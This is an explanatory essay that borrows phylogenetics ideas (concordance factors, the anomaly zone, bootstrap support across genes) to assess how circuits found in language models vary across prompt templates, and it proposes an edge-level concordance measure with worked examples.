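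and each of the other two trees has probability (1/3)e^(−t).

| Branch length t | Genes that match the species tree | Genes with each alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 39.7% | 30.2% |
| 1 | 75.5% | 12.3% |
| 3 | 96.7% | 1.7% |

At t = 0.1, about 60% of genes contradict the true clade of A and B. Suppose a biologist knows every gene tree exactly, takes the most common one as the species tree, and bootstraps by resampling whole genes. If the gene trees occur in the expected proportions, the clade will get about 80% support with 100 genes and more than 99.9% with 1,000. These values correctly measure repeatability, but a reader who sees "100%" could easily assume that the genes agree.

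### Concordance factors

A concordance factor is the share of genes, or of the genome, whose own history contains a given clade. In 2007, David Baum proposed the term, and Ané and colleagues developed a Bayesian method for estimating concordance factors. In the example above, the concordance factor of the clade {A, B} is about 40% whether we sample 100 genes or 10,000.

In *New Methods to Calculate Concordance Factors for Phylogenomic Datasets*, Minh, Hahn and Lanfear (2020) implemented two versions of the concordance factor. The gene concordance factor is the percentage of decisive gene trees that contain a branch, where a gene tree is decisive if it has enough species to confirm or contradict the branch. The site concordance factor is the percentage of decisive DNA sites that support the branch. They present both as supplements to the usual support values.

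Biologists now calculate concordance because they have learned to distrust high support from large datasets. *Resolving relationships in the radiation of Australia’s largest pea clade* warns that large sets of genes often give high support despite abundant conflict between gene trees, so it calculates site concordance factors.

Low concordance can also come from errors in the gene trees. Suppose all genes share one history, but each gene is so short that biologists infer its tree correctly only 70% of the time. The gene concordance factor will then be about 70%, although the genes do not really disagree. Site concordance factors have a similar weakness, because the same mutation can arise twice at one site. *Updated site concordance factors minimize effects of homoplasy and taxon sampling* (Mo, Lanfear and colleagues, 2022) introduced a likelihood-based version that reduces this error but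 does not remove it.

### When the commonest gene tree is wrong

With three species, the most common gene tree always matches the species tree. In *Discordance of Species Trees with Their Most Likely Gene Trees*, Degnan and Rosenberg (2006) proved that the two can differ with four species, and that with five or more, every possible species tree has some branch lengths at which they differ. Degnan and Rosenberg call these branch lengths the anomaly zone.

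Suppose the species tree is (((A,B),C),D) and its internal branches are so short that no gene copies join until all four have reached the oldest population. The copies then join at random, in one of 18 equally likely sequences, since six pairs could join first and three could join second. The balanced gene tree ((A,B),(C,D)) has probability 2/18 because either pair can join first, while a gene tree that matches the species tree has probability 1/18 because its joins can happen in only one order.

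The branches do not have to be quite that short. If both are 0.1 coalescent units long, the same model gives these probabilities:

| Gene tree | Probability |
|---|---|
| (((A,B),C),D), the species tree | 10.4% |
| ((A,B),(C,D)) | 12.8% |
| ((A,C),(B,D)) | 9.9% |
| ((A,D),(B,C)) | 9.9% |
| Eleven other trees together | 57.0% |

With 10,000 genes, the wrong tree leads the species tree by about 240 genes, which is five times the standard deviation of the lead. Nearly every bootstrap replicate would therefore yield the wrong tree. Degnan and Rosenberg show that the problem disappears for four species if the deeper internal branch is at least 0.27 units long. Some real species have branches shorter than such limits. *Gene flow and an anomaly zone complicate phylogenomic inference* describes the problem in a family of songbirds that diversified rapidly.

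Majority-rule consensus fails less badly in this example. The most common clade, {A, B}, appears in only 32% of gene trees, so the consensus is completely unresolved. Programs that then add minority clades in order of frequency would return the right tree here, because {A, B, C} (24%) is more common than {C, D} (20%). If both branches were 0.01 units long, {C, D} would appear in 22% of gene trees and {A, B, C} in only 17%, and those programs would return the wrong tree.

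Pooling the DNA of all the genes into one table does not reliably fix the problem, because the analysis then assumes that every site evolved on the same tree, which is another source of systematic error. It is safer to count gene trees for three species at a time, because the most common tree is then always the right one, and to build the full species tree from the results.

### Circuits that depend on the template

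The nearest counterpart of a gene is a prompt, or a group of prompts with the same sentence template. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts instead of averaging over them. They chose a circuit size at which the average circuit came reasonably close to the full model, and measured the overlap between every pair of circuits. This comparison revealed the two groups of agreement templates in GPT-2 small. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but had almost no edges in common between groups.

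They also tested one circuit on another prompt. The two prompts were "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent", which calls for a singular verb. The two circuits had 712 and 754 edges and shared about 164, for a Jaccard index of 0.126. The table gives the probability of the correct verbs minus that of the incorrect ones.

| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
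|---|---|---|---|
| Senators | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Teachers | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

The circuit from the senators prompt made the model rank the wrong verb above the right one on the teachers prompt, but the circuit from the teachers prompt worked fairly well on the senators prompt. Wu and colleagues presented this single pair as an illustration, so it does not establish how common such reversals are.

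Wu and colleagues then asked whether a model with fewer connections would have to use one circuit for all templates. They analysed small coding models that other researchers had trained with most weights set to zero. On a task about closing quotation marks, circuits for different templates overlapped by 0.31 to 0.34 on average in models with sparse weights alone, compared with about 0.37 in ordinary models. Overlap rose as the sparse models became sparser, but so did overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks. Sparsity therefore did not clearly make the templates share one circuit.

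Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, studied indirect object identification with a different method. For each attention head, it finds the earlier components whose output caused the head to attend to a particular word. It also records the direction in the activations that carried the information, which they call a signal. The method needs only one run of the model per prompt, so every prompt can have its own circuit.

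Their prompts combined 15 wordings with two orders of the names. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", the recipient, Mary, comes first, while in the other order John does. They compared circuits by their edges and signals together and grouped similar ones. GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly into two clusters, one for each name order, and the wording made no clear difference. Pythia-160M's circuits formed more clusters, which were small and followed the wording. The prompts for one task can therefore divide into different families in different models.

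In GPT-2 small, one attention head that copies the recipient's name to the output appears in the typical circuits of both clusters, but it receives very different signals in each. When the recipient's name comes second, four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair. When the name comes first, the copying head receives more general cues about parallel structure. A language model generated these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive but not conclusive.

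*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines circuits in models that rate text. Rewording the instructions changed the circuits about as much as resampling the data did. In one case, the Jaccard index was 0.75 between circuits for the original and reworded instructions, and 0.65 to 0.70 between circuits from two halves of the same data. Renaming the labels in the prompt, however, lowered the overlap by a further 10 to 25 points.

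### Testing a circuit on another version of the task

Low overlap between circuits is weak evidence of different mechanisms, so *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tests whether circuits work on each other's prompts. The researchers made 32 variants of four tasks, each with 600 prompts for discovery and 200 for testing. Paired variants differed in only one respect, such as active or passive voice. For each variant, the researchers used EAP-IG to find a circuit with 5% of the model's edges.

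To test a transfer from variant i to variant j, they ran both circuits on j's test prompts. The shortfall is the faithfulness of j's own circuit minus that of i's circuit. Some shortfall could come from the choice of test prompts, so they estimated a noise floor for each variant. They drew two bootstrap samples of the variant's test prompts, measured its own circuit's faithfulness on each, and recorded the difference. They repeated this 2,000 times and set the noise floor at the 95th percentile of the differences. A transfer failed if the shortfall exceeded the larger of the two variants' noise floors.

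| Task | Transfer works both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Matching objects to boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

One-way transfer was by far the most common result. In one task, the prompt listed eight objects in eight boxes and asked what was in one of them. When Qwen2.5-7B had to recall the eighth object, the circuit for that position had a faithfulness of 0.93 and the circuit for the first position only 0.27. But the circuit for the eighth position also worked when the model had to recall the first object. It may contain everything needed for the first position and more, in which case the two circuits are not rival mechanisms.

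The seven failures in both directions are better evidence. Three of them, one in each model, came from replacing names with labels such as "Person X". But the noise floor accounts only for the choice of test prompts. Discovering the circuit again with new prompts from the same variant would also give a somewhat different circuit, which might fall short too. In two of the seven pairs, one of the shortfalls exceeded the floor by less than two percentage points. A better floor would come from comparing two circuits, each discovered with a separate half of the same variant's prompts.

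Edge overlap predicted transfer poorly. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. Even circuits from separate halves of the same variant scored only 0.58.

The study also shows how pooling can affect the inferred circuit when the mechanisms really differ. The researchers mixed equal numbers of addition and box-task prompts and looked for one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B.

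| Circuit from | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both tasks mixed | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The pooled circuit worked on both tasks, although neither separate circuit worked on the other's task. Of its edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. A circuit can therefore have a high faithfulness score without being a single mechanism. Bootstrap support would not reveal the mixture either, because every replicate would contain roughly equal numbers of prompts from each task. Pooling can also lose a mechanism. With EAP instead of EAP-IG, the pooled circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on boxes.

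The researchers propose grouping prompts by their edge scores before looking for circuits. For the seven pairs that failed in both directions, the grouping largely separated the two variants without using their labels, although the researchers chose the number of groups in advance. For the other pairs, the groups' circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups.

### One mechanism or several

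Wu and colleagues conclude that models use redundant algorithms for different templates. Since the number of possible templates is unlimited, they doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task. Makou and colleagues' 75 circuits differed in structure but were almost interchangeable, and they argue that structural differences alone are not evidence of different mechanisms. They also point out that Franco and colleagues did not test whether circuits transfer between prompt families.

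Makou and colleagues changed only the words of the prompt, while the other researchers changed its form, so both could be right about the prompts they studied. There is also evidence that prompts of quite different forms share attention heads. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares two styles of prompting, at least one of which uses examples, and finds that on average 73% of the attention heads that represent the task are the same.

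The number of mechanisms may also depend on the similarity threshold a researcher chooses. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each operand, then compared the types by their rankings of edge scores in Gemma-2-2B. When Sun linked types with a rank correlation of at least 0.4, all 64 formed one family. At 0.6 there were roughly five families, and as the threshold approached 1, almost every type became its own family.

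Tests of function depend less on such a threshold. Three of them together would do much to settle the question for two templates, A and B.

| Test | Expected with one mechanism | Expected with two mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Run A's circuit on B's prompts, and the reverse | Each works about as well as the other's own circuit | Both fail |
| In the full model, disable the edges found only in A's circuit | A and B suffer about equally | Only A suffers |
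| Swap intermediate activations between A's and B's prompts | The output follows the swapped activation | The swap has little effect or disrupts the answer |

The second test is the most informative. A transfer can fail merely because the discovery method missed some edges that B needs, but that explanation is much less likely if disabling one set of edges harms only A and disabling another harms only B. Backup components could still hide the damage, so finding no effect would be inconclusive.

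The data-driven study includes a rough version of the first test for the two name orders that Franco and colleagues examined. The table shows the faithfulness of circuits found in GPT-2 small by EAP-IG and by directly patching every edge.

| Circuit from prompts with | Method | Recipient first | Recipient second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient first | EAP-IG | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Recipient second | EAP-IG | 0.55 | 0.85 |
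| Recipient first | Direct patching | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Recipient second | Direct patching | 0.93 | 0.94 |

The circuit derived from prompts with the recipient second works on both orders. With direct patching, it does better on the other order than that order's own circuit does. This is evidence against two completely separate mechanisms, but it is compatible with a partly shared one, in which the model finds the recipient in different ways and then uses the same final copying step. These circuits, unlike Franco and colleagues', do not distinguish signals within an edge, so the same edges could also carry different information for the two orders.

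If mechanisms can be partly shared, asking whether two whole circuits are the same is too coarse. Researchers need to know which edges the templates have in common.

### The concordance of an edge

A concordance factor for circuits would answer that question. For each edge, it is the share of templates whose own circuit contains that edge. Researchers could also calculate it over individual prompts, although single-prompt circuits are noisier.

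Suppose a researcher has ten templates with 100 prompts each and keeps every edge whose average effect exceeds 0.10 in absolute value. Within each template, an edge's effect has a standard deviation of 0.1 across prompts. The table shows five edges. Pooled support comes from resampling all 1,000 prompts.

| Edge | Effect in each template | Pooled average | Pooled support | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
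| a | 0.30 in all ten | 0.30 | 100% | 100% |
| b | 0.30 in templates 1–6, otherwise 0 | 0.18 | 100% | 60% |
| c | 0.30 in templates 7–10, otherwise 0 | 0.12 | Over 99.9% | 40% |
| d | 0.25 in templates 1–3, otherwise 0 | 0.075 | 0% | 30% |
| e | 0.30 in templates 1–5, −0.30 in the rest | 0 | 0% | 100% |

The pooled circuit is {a, b, c}, with nearly perfect support for all three edges, but no template uses both b and c. The pooled circuit also leaves out d, which matters in three templates, and e, which matters in all ten but has opposite effects that cancel out. Pooled support correctly predicts that new prompts from the same templates would give the same circuit, but only the concordance column shows that this circuit matches none of the templates.

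Resampling whole templates would lower the support for c to about 62%, and the researcher would see that c depends on the choice of templates. But if the researcher added many more templates in the same proportions, the support would approach 100% while the concordance of c would stay near 40%.

Like bootstrap support, concordance does not show which edges occur together. Edges b and d have concordances of 60% and 30%, but readers can't tell from those percentages that d occurs only in templates that also use b. Researchers should therefore publish a list of which edges each template contains. In this example, readers could use the list to immediately separate templates 1–6 from 7–10.

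Concordance figures also need a baseline, because errors in the individual circuits lower concordance just as errors in gene trees do. A Jaccard index of 0.58 between two halves of the same variant means that circuits of equal size share about 73% of their edges. An edge that the model uses for every template could therefore have a concordance well below 100% because discovery sometimes misses it. Researchers can estimate this effect by splitting each template's prompts in half and measuring how often an edge found in one half reappears in the other.

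Concordance also depends on the rule for matching edges. Franco and colleagues compared circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts in a multilingual model and found that the languages shared components but often used different signals. An edge could have 100% concordance across the four languages if researchers matched only components, but much less if they also matched signals.

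### No species tree behind the prompts

Low concordance has a clear interpretation in the simplest biological model, where there is one species tree and gene trees differ from it because of chance in the ancestral populations. The formula predicts how much they should differ. It also predicts that the two alternative trees for three species should be equally common. If 40% of gene trees match the species tree, 45% match one alternative and 15% match the other, biologists have reason to suspect gene flow between species or some other cause.

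Circuit researchers have no such model. The circuits for different templates may not come from one underlying mechanism, and even if they do, no formula predicts how often an edge should be missing. A concordance of 40% could mean that the model has a separate mechanism for 40% of the templates, or a single mechanism with an optional step. It could also mean that circuit discovery often misses the edge. Only further tests, such as disabling the edge in the full model, can distinguish these cases.

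The result also depends on the choice of templates. A genome contains a definite set of genes, so the share of them with a given history is a fact about the species, but there is no definite set of templates for subject–verb agreement. If the researcher in the example added ten more templates like templates 7–10, the concordance of c would rise from 40% to 70% even though the model had not changed. For the figure to describe ordinary use, the researcher would have to weight templates by how often they occur in real text.

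Biologists face a milder version of this problem when species hybridise, because the true history is then a network that contains several trees. *In the light of deep coalescence* adapts the anomaly zone to such networks, and counts a gene tree as anomalous only if it is more probable than every tree inside the network. Circuits for several templates may need a similar description, with some edges common to all templates and others specific to particular groups.
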